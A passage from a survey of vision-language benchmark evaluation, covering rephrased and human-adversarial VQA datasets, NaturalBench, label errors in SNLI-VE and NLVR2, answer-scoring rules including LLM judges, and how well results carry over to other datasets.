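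Gardner and colleagues chose not to use a model to select the edits, because that would bias the test towards one model's faults. They point out that contrast sets can show that a model lacks an ability but cannot confirm that it has one, since nobody can try every possible edit. They tested only one model on NLVR2, so their result does not show whether the gains after LXMERT carried over to edited items.

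### Rephrased and implied questions

VQA-Rephrasings changes the wording of questions but keeps their answers. To build it, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, took one question for each of the 40,504 photos in VQA v2's validation set and asked people to rephrase it three times, showing them its answer. Other people checked that each new version was grammatical and had the same meaning, and sent back about 1% for rewriting. The dataset has 162,016 questions, including the originals.

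The table gives VQA accuracy on the original and the rephrased questions. The last column is the share of groups in which a model earned at least some credit on all four wordings. "CC" marks the training method that Shah and colleagues propose, in which the model also generates a new question from its own answer and must then answer that question correctly.

| Model | Original wording | Rephrased | All four wordings right (%) |
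|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 59.08 | 46.87 | 32.76 |
| Up-Down | 61.51 | 51.22 | 34.47 |
| Up-Down + CC | 62.44 | 52.58 | 42.55 |
| Pythia | 64.08 | 54.20 | 39.49 |
| Pythia + CC | 64.52 | 55.65 | 44.30 |
| BAN | 64.97 | 55.87 | 39.87 |
| BAN + CC | 65.87 | 56.59 | 48.18 |

Every model lost about 9 to 12 points when only the wording of the questions changed, but the ranking of the four ordinary models stayed the same. Part of the loss may be due to flaws in the new questions. For example, one rephrased question about the number of parking meters begins "Do you know how many", so "yes" is a reasonable answer but would receive no credit.

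CC raised BAN's score on VQA v2's test-dev from 69.64 to 69.87, a gain close to the threshold of statistical significance. It raised the share of groups in which BAN answered all four wordings correctly by more than eight points. Accuracy on the rephrased questions rose by only 0.7 points, however, so CC mainly concentrated the correct answers in fewer groups. A user who phrases the same question in different ways would notice the added consistency, though it has little effect on a leaderboard score.

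Pretraining raised accuracy on the rephrased questions. After fine-tuning on the VQA v2 training set alone, UNITER's smaller version scored 64.56 on them, about 8 points above BAN with CC. Its lead over the same model on test-dev was only about 3 points, so the pretraining gain doesn't depend on the wording of the benchmark's questions.

*Adversarial VQA* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2021), the source of the UNITER figures, also tested the model on questions whose answers are tied to other questions. In VQA-LOL, a program combines yes/no questions from VQA v2 with words such as "and" and "not". For example, the answers to "Is there a dog?" and "Is the dog asleep?" determine the answer to "Is there a dog and is it not asleep?" UNITER scored 54.54 on one part of VQA-LOL and 50.00 on the other, about the same as random guessing. It had evidently not learned to combine its answers by simple logic,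 a skill VQA v2 seldom requires.

VQA-Introspect pairs a question that needs some reasoning with simpler questions about what is visible, whose answers the reasoning depends on. UNITER answered both the main question and the simpler one correctly in 56.80% of cases, against 50.05% for the best earlier model that Li and colleagues list. The gain from pretraining carried over to this test, as it did to rephrased questions.

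### Questions that people wrote to make a model fail

Edited items test changes that researchers thought of in advance, but a person who can question a model directly may find other faults. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) built the AdVQA dataset by having people question MoViE+MCAN, the winner of the 2020 VQA Challenge.

Crowdworkers saw a COCO photo, typed a question and received the model's answer at once. They continued until the model gave a wrong answer or they had tried at least ten questions. Two other workers then checked that the answer was wrong and that the photo was necessary and sufficient to answer the question, and a third settled disagreements. Ten people answered each question that passed these checks, as in VQA v2. The workers needed about five attempts and four minutes for each confirmed failure. The dataset has 28,522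 questions.

| Model | VQA v2 test-dev | AdVQA test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.78 | 91.18 |
| Most common answer for each answer type | – | 27.39 |
| BERT, question only | 39.47 | 26.90 |
| MoViE+MCAN, the copy that workers questioned | 73.56 | 10.33 |
| MoViE+MCAN, trained with another seed | 71.36 | 26.64 |
| MMBT | 58.00 | 26.70 |
| VisualBERT | 70.37 | 28.70 |
| UNITER, large | 73.57 | 26.94 |
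| M4C, which can read text in photos | 67.66 | 33.52 |

People did better on AdVQA than on VQA v2, so AdVQA's questions are not obscure. The models did very badly, and most scored no higher than a program that gives the most common answer for each type of question, although that program had the advantage of being told the type.

The ranking also changed. Across the eleven models that took both the image and the question and were fine-tuned on VQA v2, excluding the copy that workers questioned, the rank correlation between VQA v2 and AdVQA scores is −0.5, so the order was closer to reversed than preserved. MMBT and the large UNITER are more than 15 points apart on VQA v2 and a quarter of a point apart on AdVQA. All but M4C are within 3.6 points of each other on AdVQA, so much of the reordering involves small gaps.

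M4C's lead is larger, plausibly because it can read text in photos. About 15% of the AdVQA validation questions can be answered with text that a program finds in the photo, such as the brand of a television. This ability helps M4C little on VQA v2, where it trails the large UNITER by six points. Questions about numbers make up 42% of the AdVQA test set, against 12% of test-dev, and these models have long been weak at counting.

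Li and colleagues collected their dataset, also called Adversarial VQA, in three rounds. For each question, a program picked one of three models at random (LXMERT or one of two sizes of UNITER), and the worker had up to five attempts to make it answer incorrectly. After each round, the team added the new questions to the models' training data. The photos came from the web, Reddit posts and films instead of COCO, so they were not in the models' VQA v2 training data.

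Workers needed fewer than two attempts on average to defeat a model, and the models did not become harder to defeat over the three rounds. Workers marked 48.9% of questions as model failures in the first round, 56.1% in the second and 50.7% in the third. Li and colleagues classified 300 questions from each round by hand. Almost 30% required counting, about 21% common sense and 15% reading text, and a question could belong to several groups.

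| Model, trained on VQA v2 and Visual Genome questions | VQA v2 test-dev | Adversarial VQA test |
|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | 67.60 | 19.71 |
| ClipBERT | 69.08 | 21.16 |
| LXMERT | 72.31 | 19.31 |
| UNITER, base | 72.70 | 18.81 |
| UNITER, large | 73.82 | 20.55 |

ClipBERT, which takes the whole image as input instead of detected regions, ranks second from last on VQA v2 and first on the adversarial questions, though the scores are again close together. Extra training on the adversarial questions raised the base UNITER's score on them from 18.81 to 24.10 and left its VQA v2 score unchanged.

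The random-photo penalty that had done so well on VQA-CP slightly lowered Up-Down's validation score on the adversarial questions, from 23.91 to 23.79. This is further evidence that the penalty's earlier gain depended on how VQA-CP reverses the answers.

### How far the choice of model distorts the result

Both datasets keep only questions that a model got wrong, which lowers scores even for other models that are just as good. Suppose two models each get 73% of ordinary questions right, and exactly one of them is right on 12% of the questions. The first model gets 27% of the questions wrong, and the second gets 6% right that the first gets wrong. On a test of only the first model's failures, the first scores zero and the second scores 6/27, or about 22%.

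On AdVQA, the copy of MoViE+MCAN that workers questioned scored 10.33 (above zero because of partial credit for less common answers), while a copy with another seed scored 26.64. Sheng and colleagues concluded that workers had to some extent tailored their questions to that one trained copy. They note that the gap could also have arisen because they chose the best training checkpoint for every other model on AdVQA's validation questions.

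A score near 27 on AdVQA is therefore not evidence that a model can answer only a quarter of hard questions. The failure rate during collection is a better guide, because it includes the questions that the model got right. Workers asked 75,669 questions, and other people confirmed that MoViE+MCAN answered 37.7% of them wrongly. Its VQA accuracy of 73.56 means it lost about 26 points on ordinary questions, so people trying to defeat it raised its failures by perhaps half, far less than the fall in accuracy from 73.56 to 10.33 suggests.

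Using several models to collect the questions only partly reduces the problem. Up-Down and ClipBERT were not used to collect Adversarial VQA, yet they did about as badly as the three models that were. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that the questions expose general weaknesses. That is fair, since the failures carry over to other models, but all of these models were trained on VQA v2 and probably share many errors for that reason.

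Selection also makes the scores poor at separating good models from bad ones. When Li and colleagues trained the base UNITER model without photos, its VQA v2 score fell from 72.70 to 45.81. On the three rounds of adversarial questions, it scored 17.82, 17.03 and 21.32 without photos, and 17.91, 18.55 and 20.17 with them. Because removing the photos made almost no difference on these rounds, their scores can't measure how well a model uses photos. Li and colleagues recommend reporting both scores and describe their dataset as a complement to VQA v2, not a replacement.

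### NaturalBench

*NaturalBench* (2024) describes a newer test that combines paired photos with difficult examples but does not require people to question a model. Its developers started with captioned photos, many from Flickr30k, the source of SNLI-VE's images. They looked for pairs that CLIP or BLIP-2, two models that match images with text, assigned to the wrong captions. ChatGPT then used the two captions to write questions that would have a different answer for each photo. Two people checked every answer, and the developers kept only those both agreed on.

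Each NaturalBench test item has two photos and two questions. The right answer changes when either the photo or the question changes, so a model that repeats an answer will make errors. VQA v2 balances its questions in a similar way, but NaturalBench also balances the photos. Its "group accuracy" metric counts an item as correct only if the model gets all four combinations right. On yes/no questions, random guessing would do this about 6% of the time.

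The developers checked the design by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, a language model, on half of the questions and answers without the photos. It scored at chance on the other half. When fine-tuned the same way on six popular benchmarks, GPT-3.5 scored clearly above chance and sometimes matched LLaVA-1.5, which was given the images. One of the six was MMStar. Its developers had removed questions that language models could answer without the images, but the correct answer to its yes/no questions was still "yes" three times as often as "no".

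People scored above 90% on NaturalBench. GPT-4o, the best of the 55 models tested, which included other leading systems of 2024, trailed them by more than 50 points. The gap is larger in group accuracy than it would be on single answers, because a model must get all four answers in a group right. A model that gets 80% of single answers right, with independent errors, gets all four right 41% of the time. The paper also found that models often gave the same answer to both photos, as HieCoAtt had done on VQA v2's pairs years earlier.

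The NaturalBench paper stresses that the benchmark did not target any particular question-answering model. But its photos were selected because CLIP and BLIP-2 confuse them, and some of the tested models, including LLaVA-1.5, use CLIP to read images. Those models may have inherited CLIP's confusions, much as HieCoAtt suffered because VGGNet was used to choose the lookalikes. Fine-tuning on half of the test items, this time with photos, raised group accuracy by 9 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 10 for GPT-4o, so training could reduce part of the deficit. All of these results are for models at least two years old, and the systems of 2026 have probably narrowed the gap.

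## Human re-labelling and the scoring rule

Every test described so far counts an answer as right if it matches reference answers that people supplied. Annotators make mistakes and disagree, and the scoring rule can reject a correct answer. These faults matter most at high scores, where a model can gain points by reproducing the annotators' errors or preferred wording. SNLI-VE has the clearest labelling problem, and several teams have measured it.

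### Why a photo overturns "neutral"

A photo can show what its caption leaves out. *e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the caption "A man and woman getting married" with the hypothesis "A man and woman inside a church." The caption does not mention the place, so "neutral" was the right label in SNLI. The photo shows an open-air wedding, so the right label in SNLI-VE is "contradiction". A photo can also confirm a hypothesis, as in an example from Do and colleagues where a sentence about a crowd being outdoors was labelled neutral, although the photo clearly shows the crowd outdoors.

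*Grounded Textual Entailment* (Vu, Greco and colleagues, 2018) matched SNLI's sentence pairs with their photos to measure how often the photo makes the original label wrong. At least two people checked each of 527 random pairs from SNLI's test set. Given the photo, 31% of the neutral labels were wrong, compared with only about 1% of the entailment and contradiction labels. Do and colleagues checked another 150 neutral items and found 30.6% wrong.

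Later papers repeated the 31% and the 1%, but these figures leave out labels that were already wrong for the caption. Vu and colleagues found such errors in 7% of entailment labels, 16% of contradiction labels and 2% of neutral labels. One caption describes a muzzled greyhound running around a track, and "The dog is racing other dogs" is labelled as entailment in SNLI. Some of these labels may be right for the photo, which in this example could show the other dogs.

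### How crowdworkers re-labelled the test set

Do and colleagues collected new labels for every neutral item in the validation and test sets. Three workers judged each item, and each had to choose a label, highlight the words in the hypothesis that led to it, and write an explanation using at least half of those words. Each batch of ten items contained one hidden check item whose label three of the researchers had agreed on, and the web page rejected the whole batch if the worker got it wrong.

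The team dropped the 5.5% of neutral test items on which all three workers chose different labels. Of the remaining neutral items, about 62% stayed neutral, 21% became contradictions and 17% became entailments. The team did not re-label the other two classes or the training data. By the published counts, about 2,100 (12%) of the 17,574 remaining test items changed label.

To check the result, the researchers labelled 150 re-annotated validation items themselves and disagreed with 18 of them, an error rate of 12%, down from about 31%. They attributed 12 of the 18 disagreements to ambiguous items and six to workers' mistakes.

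Ambiguity is common in SNLI-VE. When three of the researchers independently labelled 100 random examples, all three agreed on only 54, and exactly two agreed on 45. On average, a pair of them agreed about 69% of the time. They traced the disagreements mainly to hypotheses that describe an emotion in a face ("sad woman"), depend on taste ("the sign is ugly") or use vague terms such as "crowded". Some people would say the woman in one photo looks sad, and even a sharper picture might not resolve the disagreement.

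Kayser and colleagues report that 39% of the neutral labels changed. This does not independently confirm Do and colleagues' 38%, because both papers describe the same labelling procedure with 2,060 workers. In a separate check of 535 items, Kayser and colleagues found errors in 38.6% of the neutral labels, 9.7% of the entailment labels and 8.6% of the contradiction labels. The last two rates are far above the 1% that others had cited. They suggest that the ambiguity of the task may explain the difference.

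### What a flawless judge would score

These error rates limit how well a perfect judge could do on the original test set. Suppose the judge always gives the right label for the photo. It then loses a point wherever the official label is wrong. With three classes of equal size, 31% errors in the neutral class and 1% in the others, the judge scores

1 − (0.31 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.89

or 89%. OFA, the model with the highest published score on SNLI-VE, got 91.2%. Even if OFA had been right on every correctly labelled item, at least 2.2 points of its score would have to come from agreeing with labels that annotators rejected. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates.

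| Source of the error rates | Neutral (%) | Entailment (%) | Contradiction (%) | Flawless judge (%) | OFA's excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues, errors caused by the photo | 31 | 1 | 1 | 89.0 | 2.2 |
| Crowdworkers' labels, 1% assumed for the other classes | 39 | 1 | 1 | 86.3 | 4.9 |
| Kayser and colleagues' own check | 38.6 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 81.0 | 10.2 |
| Vu and colleagues, including errors already in SNLI | 33 | 8 | 17 | 80.7 | 10.5 |

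A model can learn to reproduce rejected labels because the training data contains the same errors. If 31% of the 176,000 neutral training items are wrong, about 55,000 examples train the model to answer "neutral" when the photo shows whether the hypothesis is true or false. In a typical case, the hypothesis adds a detail to the caption, such as a location, and that detail is a clue to the label.

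The limit is uncertain. The first estimate depends on 171 neutral items, so its 31% could be off by about seven points either way and the limit by more than two, enough to bring it close to OFA's score. The larger estimates leave a wider margin, but about 12% of the crowdworkers' new labels are doubtful too. On an ambiguous item, the old label may be as defensible as the new one, in which case a model that agrees with the old label has not made a mistake. Even so, the calculation makes gains beyond the high 80s on the original SNLI-VE labels weak evidence that a model reads photos better.

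### Scores on the corrected labels

If a model's high score on the original test set depended partly on wrong labels, its score should fall when the labels are corrected. Published results show this drop for OFA but not for two older models. In *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training*, Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OFA on the corrected data to give a label and a written reason, and called the result OFA-X.

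| Model | Original labels (%) | Corrected labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | 73.0 | 73.2 |
| UNITER | 78.3 or 79.4 | 79.4 |
| OFA, base (OFA-X on corrected labels) | 89.2 | 77.6 |
| OFA, large (OFA-X on corrected labels) | 90.2 | 80.9 |
| OFA, huge (OFA-X on corrected labels) | 91.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision, fine-tuned | – | 83.3 |

The lower figure for UNITER follows from Huang and colleagues' comparison, in which SOHO scored 84.95%, 6.67 points higher than UNITER. The two UNITER figures are probably for the model's two sizes. For Up-Down, the corrected figure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the three labels. Do and colleagues used it because only a fifth of the corrected labels are neutral.

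OFA loses 9 to 12 points, while Up-Down and UNITER lose nothing. Training OFA to write explanations does not cause the loss, since a large version that Plüster and colleagues trained to give only labels scored 81.4%. Starting from the version of OFA that its developers had fine-tuned on SNLI-VE gave 81.5%.

One possible cause is that OFA had learned the patterns in the original labels better than the older models had. Another is that OFA may have received the captions included in its public SNLI-VE data files. OFA-X receives only the photo and a question of the form "Does the image describe" followed by the hypothesis. If the original OFA also received the caption, it would naturally have agreed with labels that were right for the caption but wrong for the photo. Plüster and colleagues describe their prompt as the one OFA's developers used, which counts somewhat against the caption explanation.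 Testing the original OFA on the corrected labels, with and without captions, would settle the question.

The corrected test set also differs from the original in which items it includes. Kayser and colleagues wanted good explanations for each item, so they filtered the data further and kept 14,740 test items. Among other things, they removed items whose hypothesis nearly repeated the caption, most of which were entailments. For the training data, they ran a text model on all five captions of each photo and dropped neutral items that the captions together seemed to contradict or entail. This lowered the error rate among neutral training labels from 39% to 24% on their own sample, but only to 30% when they tested the filter against the crowdworkers' labels.

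Models trained on the corrected dataset therefore still learn from many wrong labels, though their test scores can rise further before errors in the test labels limit them. If 12% of the re-labelled items and 1% of the others are wrong, a flawless judge would score about 95%. With the higher error rates that Kayser and colleagues found in the other two classes, the score would be about 90%.

In 2025, Pitta and colleagues reported 83.3% for their fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and compared it with 80.9% for the large version of OFA-X. The huge version is only 1.2 points behind Llama. If the two models differ on 12% of the items, and results on the same photo have a correlation of 0.1, a lead must exceed about 0.9 points to be significant. Llama's 1.2-point lead exceeds this, but it comes from a single run with a model about twelve times the size of OFA-X.

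### NLVR2: labels that people checked before release

Suhr and colleagues removed most of the doubtful labels from NLVR2 before publishing the test sets. They dropped every development and test item on which two or more of four extra workers disagreed with the label. Judging by the published totals, this removed about 1,200 items, or 5.5%.

Agreement among the workers was high even before this step. Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa are both 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.906 before the removal and 0.912 after it, and kappa rose from 0.814 to 0.889.

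Few wrong labels can have survived, because a wrong label would have stayed only if at least three of the four extra workers had agreed with it. Workers matched the existing labels about 93% of the time before the removal. If each independently had a 7% chance of error, three or more would have backed a wrong label less than 0.2% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, since an awkward sentence can mislead several workers at once. Even so, a flawless judge could score close to 100% on NLVR2, so BEiT-3's 92.6% can be read without the allowance for label errors that OFA's score on SNLI-VE needs.

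Suhr and colleagues estimated human accuracy from the same extra judgements. They grouped the judgements by worker, left out workers' judgements of their own sentences, and kept the 68 people who had judged at least 100 items. On average, these workers matched the labels 93.1% of the time before the removal and 96.1% after it.

The team acknowledges that the 96% is not directly comparable with a model's score, because each worker judged only some of the items while a model is tested on all of them. The estimate is also too high, because the team used the same judgements to decide which items to drop, so at most one of the four extra workers can be wrong on any item that remains. Removing the items that people most often got "wrong" accounts for the three-point rise. A fairer estimate would need new workers to label the final test set.

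Some human errors are slips. When workers validated items whose sentences they had written, they agreed with their own earlier choices 96.7% of the time. A model that scores above 96% would therefore beat the average worker partly by making fewer slips.

### Why ten people give different answers

VQA v2 can accept more than one answer to a question, so disagreements among its annotators directly affect its scores. For example, Goyal and colleagues' ten new answerers kept the original answer in about 9% of complementary pairs, and a model that gives that answer for both images is right both times.

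In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) studied 15,034 VQA v2 training questions whose ten answers were not identical, and 29,921 such questions from VizWiz, a set of photos and spoken questions from blind people. Five workers looked at each question and its answers, and chose all the reasons for disagreement that applied from a list of nine. The percentages below cover both datasets and count a reason if at least two of the five workers chose it.

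| Reason | Share of questions (%) |
|---|---|
| The question and photo allow more than one reading | 81.3 |
| Answers differ in their level of detail, such as "plane" and "Boeing" | 72.9 |
| Answers are synonyms, such as "round" and "circular" | 68.3 |
| Someone gave a careless answer to a simple question | 1.1 |

More than half of the questions had three reasons for differing answers. The reasons ranked in much the same order in both datasets, although difficult questions were more common in VQA v2 (about 12%, compared with 3% in VizWiz). To "Where are the baby elephants?", people answered "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad", all of which can be true of the same photo. Bhattacharya and colleagues trace some of this ambiguity to the instructions, which asked workers to write questions that would stump a robot.

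Careless workers are therefore a minor problem, and cleaning the answers as Do and colleagues cleaned SNLI-VE would leave most of the disagreement in place. Much of it comes from different wordings of the same answer or from different answers that are all correct.

### People's own score on VQA v2

People score lower on VQA v2 than the best models do. Sheng and colleagues reported a human score of 80.78 on test-dev, more than five points below the 86.1 that PaLI-X reached in 2023.

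The scoring rule explains at least part of this. A person who phrases a correct answer unusually loses points, while a model can learn which phrasing is popular. On the earlier question about cut vegetables, if the rule scores each person against the other nine, the four who said "diced" get full credit, the two who said "cubed" and the two who said "squares" get a third each, and the other two get nothing. The ten people average 0.53, while a model that picks the most popular answer gets 1.

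Fine-tuning gives a model hundreds of thousands of examples of how the annotators word their answers, which a person answering a question for the first time has not seen. Scoring above humans on VQA v2 therefore doesn't show that a model understands photos better than people do.

### How string matching rejects right answers

Exact matching penalizes models most when they were not trained on VQA v2's answers. In *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023), people judged about 22,100 answers from four models on VQA v2 and two other datasets. Five people marked each answer right or wrong after seeing the photo and question but not the reference answers.

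In 16.3% of cases, at least four of the five people judged the answer correct although its VQA accuracy was 0 or 0.3. In another 1.7%, people rejected an answer that the rule scored above 0.5. Each error of the first kind lowers a model's score by at least 0.7 of a question, and each of the second kind raises it by at most one. Across all questions, the two kinds of error together therefore make the score almost ten points lower than it would be under the people's judgements. The gap on VQA v2 alone is probably smaller, because one of the other datasets has only a single reference answer per question.

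Mañas and colleagues sorted 400 of the wrongly rejected answers by hand, grouping them by reason. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers have more than one reason.

| Why the rule rejected the answer | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The question has several valid answers | 34.25 | The sticks are for "balance" or for "pushing" |
| Too much or too little detail, or more words | 27.75 | "on the right" and "right" |
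| Synonym | 21.0 | "no entry" and "do not enter" |
| Vague question, or an evasive answer | 18.0 | "many", when asked how many sheep there are |
| The people judging were wrong | 8.25 | – |
| Another form of the same words | 5.75 | "rectangular" and "rectangle" |
| Broader or narrower term | 5.0 | "vegetables" and "carrots" |
| The model answered "unknown" | 3.75 | – |
| Unclear which object the question means | 2.0 | "billboard" and "street sign" |

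Answer wording can change how general models rank on VQA v2. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* lists 77.8 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 77.2 for GPT-4V, even with prompts that asked for short answers. Two much smaller models whose fine-tuning included some VQA v2 data scored higher. MM1-3B-Chat got 82.0, and moondream2, with 1.9 billion parameters, got 79.4. All four models date from 2024 or earlier. Wording alone could easily produce gaps of two to five points, so these gaps are not evidence that the small models understood the photos better.

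Comparisons between two fine-tuned models are safer because both have learned the expected format. But part of one model's gain over the other may still come from matching the crowd's wording more closely, and the total score does not separate this from better recognition.

### Scoring by a language model

Mañas and colleagues proposed a replacement, LAVE (LLM-Assisted VQA Evaluation), which uses a language model as the judge. First, a program discards reference answers that are much rarer than the most common one. The judge then reads the question, the remaining reference answers and the model's answer, with eight worked examples in the prompt. It writes a short reason and then a rating r of 1, 2 or 3, which becomes a score of (r − 1) / 2, so a partly correct answer gets 0.5. The judge does not see the photo, and the team left out captions because adding one raised agreement with people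 only from 66.7 to 66.9.

They compared each rule with the human judgements by Spearman correlation, which on the scale used here is 100 when both rank the answers in exactly the same order.

| Answers judged | VQA accuracy | LAVE with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 on VQA v2 | 71.5 | 74.3 |
| PromptCap on VQA v2 | 65.8 | 72.0 |
| BLIP, fine-tuned on another dataset, on VQA v2 | 84.9 | 83.6 |
| BLIP-2 on VG-QA, with one reference answer per question | 41.2 | 60.2 |
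| All nine combinations of model and dataset | 60.1 | 68.9 |

LAVE was clearly better overall, but much of its advantage came from questions with a single reference answer. VQA v2 has ten reference answers per question, which cover many alternative wordings. The gain there was three to six points for BLIP-2 and PromptCap. For BLIP, LAVE did slightly worse than exact matching. BLIP gave more wrong answers, which exact matching is good at rejecting but the judge sometimes accepted. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as the answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" Later language models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

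Simpler ways to relax the rule did less well. BERTScore correlated at only 31.5 with the human judgements. It treats "the man on the left" and "the man on the right" as nearly the same, and Agrawal and colleagues gave this reason in 2015 for avoiding such measures. A rule that gives credit for similar spelling reached 63.9, close to the 65.0 that LAVE reached with Flan-T5, an open language model.

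The workers also disagreed among themselves, so no rule could match their judgements perfectly. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.62, compared with more than 0.9 on NLVR2. Mañas and colleagues inspected the judgements and found that workers had sometimes been too lenient, and that in other cases it was hard to say whether an answer deserved partial credit.

Newer benchmarks no longer rely on exact matching alone. *MagiC* (2025) uses a language model as judge and scores answers against both a short and a detailed reference. *ReasonVQA* (2025) reports exact matching, a looser word match and similarity of meaning side by side, which shows how far a result depends on the scoring rule. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) concludes that no way of matching answers is perfect and that yes/no questions are the easiest to score. By that reasoning, NLVR2's true/false format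 and SNLI-VE's fixed labels avoid the problem of matching free-form answers. Multiple-choice tests such as MMMU also avoid it, but their scores are sensitive to how the prompt presents the options.

Changing the scoring rule for VQA v2 would be difficult. LAVE needs the reference answers, which are public only for the training and validation questions, so only the organisers could apply it to the test set. They would also need the original outputs of older models to rescore results since 2017.

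## Whether gains carry over to other data

A model that has learned to answer questions about photos should also be able to answer questions that other people collected in a different way. If its advantage disappears on those questions, it has probably learned something specific to the benchmark. Most experiments that test this use VQA v2.

### Training on one question set and testing on another

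Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, fine-tuned two pretrained models, ViLBERT and ALBEF, on each of four datasets and tested every version on all four. The datasets were VQA v2; GQA, whose questions were written by a program; Visual Genome, whose questions are about a photo or one region of it; and VizWiz, whose photos and questions come from blind people. Many VizWiz photos are blurred or don't show the object being asked about, and 28% of the questions have no answer. The table gives validation scores for the version of ALBEF that writes its own answers.

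| Tested on | Fine-tuned on VQA v2 | Fine-tuned on GQA | Fine-tuned on Visual Genome | Fine-tuned on VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 72.09 | 50.33 | 33.39 | 34.44 |
| GQA | 50.10 | 64.24 | 23.64 | 22.80 |
| Visual Genome | 39.20 | 22.79 | 44.55 | 9.13 |
| VizWiz | 19.81 | 12.50 | 12.25 | 47.14 |

The datasets differ in difficulty and scoring, so the fair comparison is between models tested on the same dataset. Visual Genome, for example, has only one reference answer per question, and even a model trained on it scores 44.55 there. The model trained on VQA v2 scores lower than the model trained on the test dataset itself, by 5.4 points on Visual Genome, 14.1 on GQA and 27.3 on VizWiz.

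VQA v2 was still the best preparation for the other three datasets. Agrawal and colleagues suspect this is because its questions are the most diverse. Size can't be the reason, because Visual Genome has about twice as many training questions. The researchers concluded that the models had mostly learned to solve particular benchmarks. The fall on VizWiz fits that conclusion better than the small fall on Visual Genome does.

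Scores can fall on a new dataset even when its photos come from the same source. *All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions* (2022) reports that a model scored 68.8 on VQA v2 but 35.9 on COCO-QA, whose questions were generated by a program from captions of COCO photos. A model trained on COCO-QA scored 70.3 on it. VQA v2 also uses COCO photos, so most of that gap must come from differences in the questions and expected answers.

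### Why scores fall

A model's score can fall on new data because the questions are harder, the expected answers are in a different style, or the model lacks a needed ability, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Agrawal and colleagues looked for evidence of each cause.

A model that can give only the answers frequent in VQA v2's training data could score at most 65.1 on Visual Genome and 43.6 on VizWiz. The real models scored at least 21.5 points below such ceilings, so missing answers don't fully explain their low scores. On the VizWiz questions whose answers are common in both datasets, ALBEF scored 28.96 when trained on VQA v2 and 52.85 when trained on VizWiz. That gap of 23.9 points is only slightly smaller than the 27.3-point gap on all VizWiz questions.

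Exact-match scoring accounts for part of the drop in accuracy on other datasets. When people judged ViLBERT's answers instead, its accuracy rose by up to 33.5 points. On most datasets it rose more for models trained on a different dataset, which narrowed the gap with models trained on the same dataset but did not close it.

Differences in how questions are worded can also lower accuracy on other data. VQA v2 questions with the answer "chair" usually ask what someone is sitting on, while GQA asks what kind of furniture something is. ViLBERT, trained on VQA v2, answered 48% of the "chair" questions correctly on VQA v2 and 38% on GQA.

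Some GQA questions are harder, such as whether a photo contains both bison and zebras. When the right answer was "no", ViLBERT trained on VQA v2 scored 24 points lower than ViLBERT trained on GQA. The same network could therefore learn to do much better, but training on VQA v2 had given it little practice.

### Whether the ranking holds

If every model loses 25 points on new data but the order stays the same, the model that scores higher on the original benchmark is still the better one. Agrawal and colleagues' results allow a small check of whether the order holds, with four models fine-tuned on VQA v2. The scores below cover only questions whose answers are common in both VQA v2 and the other dataset. For VQA v2 itself, they cover questions with answers it shares with GQA.

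| Model | VQA v2 | GQA | Visual Genome | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, writes answers | 78.03 | 51.72 | 57.33 | 28.96 |
| ALBEF, picks from a list | 76.64 | 51.06 | 55.83 | 26.23 |
| ViLBERT, picks from a list | 71.74 | 48.53 | 51.97 | 22.37 |
| ViLBERT, writes answers | 68.01 | 44.03 | 47.93 | 19.58 |

The models rank in the same order on all four datasets. The best model leads the worst by 10.0 points on VQA v2 and by 7.7 to 9.4 points on the others, so most of the advantage carried over. However, the order of the two ViLBERT versions depends on the scoring rule. When people judged the answers, the version that writes its own answers did better on every test set.

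Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *VLUE*, changed the photos and tried to keep the tasks the same. They took photos from MaRVL, a collection that native speakers of several languages gathered to represent their own cultures. Workers wrote 11,942 new VQA v2-style questions, with the same mix of question types, whose answers all came from the usual list of 3,129. For the NLVR2 task, workers translated 5,662 existing MaRVL statements about pairs of photos into English. The models had trained only on the original benchmarks.

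| Model | VQA v2 test-dev | VQA, new photos | NLVR2 Test-P | NLVR2 task, new photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 69.90 | 46.18 | 76.20 | 65.24 |
| VL-T5 | 69.80 | 46.31 | 73.60 | 73.84 |
| ViLBERT | 72.70 | 48.38 | 78.03 | 66.53 |
| UNITER | 73.82 | 47.79 | 79.98 | 66.60 |
| ALBEF | 75.84 | 51.52 | 83.14 | 73.17 |
| METER | 77.68 | 53.76 | 83.05 | 73.47 |
| X-VLM, 4 million images | 78.07 | 51.55 | 84.21 | 74.16 |
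| X-VLM, 16 million images | 78.22 | 52.57 | 84.76 | 73.02 |

Every model lost between 23 and 27 points on the VQA task. Unfamiliar objects are one likely reason. The new test may also be stricter, because each question's answer came from the person who wrote it, whereas VQA v2 has answers from ten people per question. Workers also had to write questions with different answers for two photos of the same concept, which should make guessing harder.

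The ranking on VQA v2 held up well on the new photos. Across the eight models, scores on test-dev and on the new photos have a correlation of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), and each extra point on test-dev went with about 0.8 points on the new photos. Zhou and colleagues point out that UNITER leads ViLBERT on test-dev but trails it on the new photos. The reversal is only 0.6 points, within sampling error for a test of this size.

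For NLVR2 the correlation between scores on the original and new test sets is only 0.46, almost entirely because of VL-T5, which scored about the same on both while every other model lost 9.6 to 13.4 points. Without VL-T5 the correlation is again 0.95. Zhou and colleagues put the overall correlation at 0.75 and conclude that the new sets add information.

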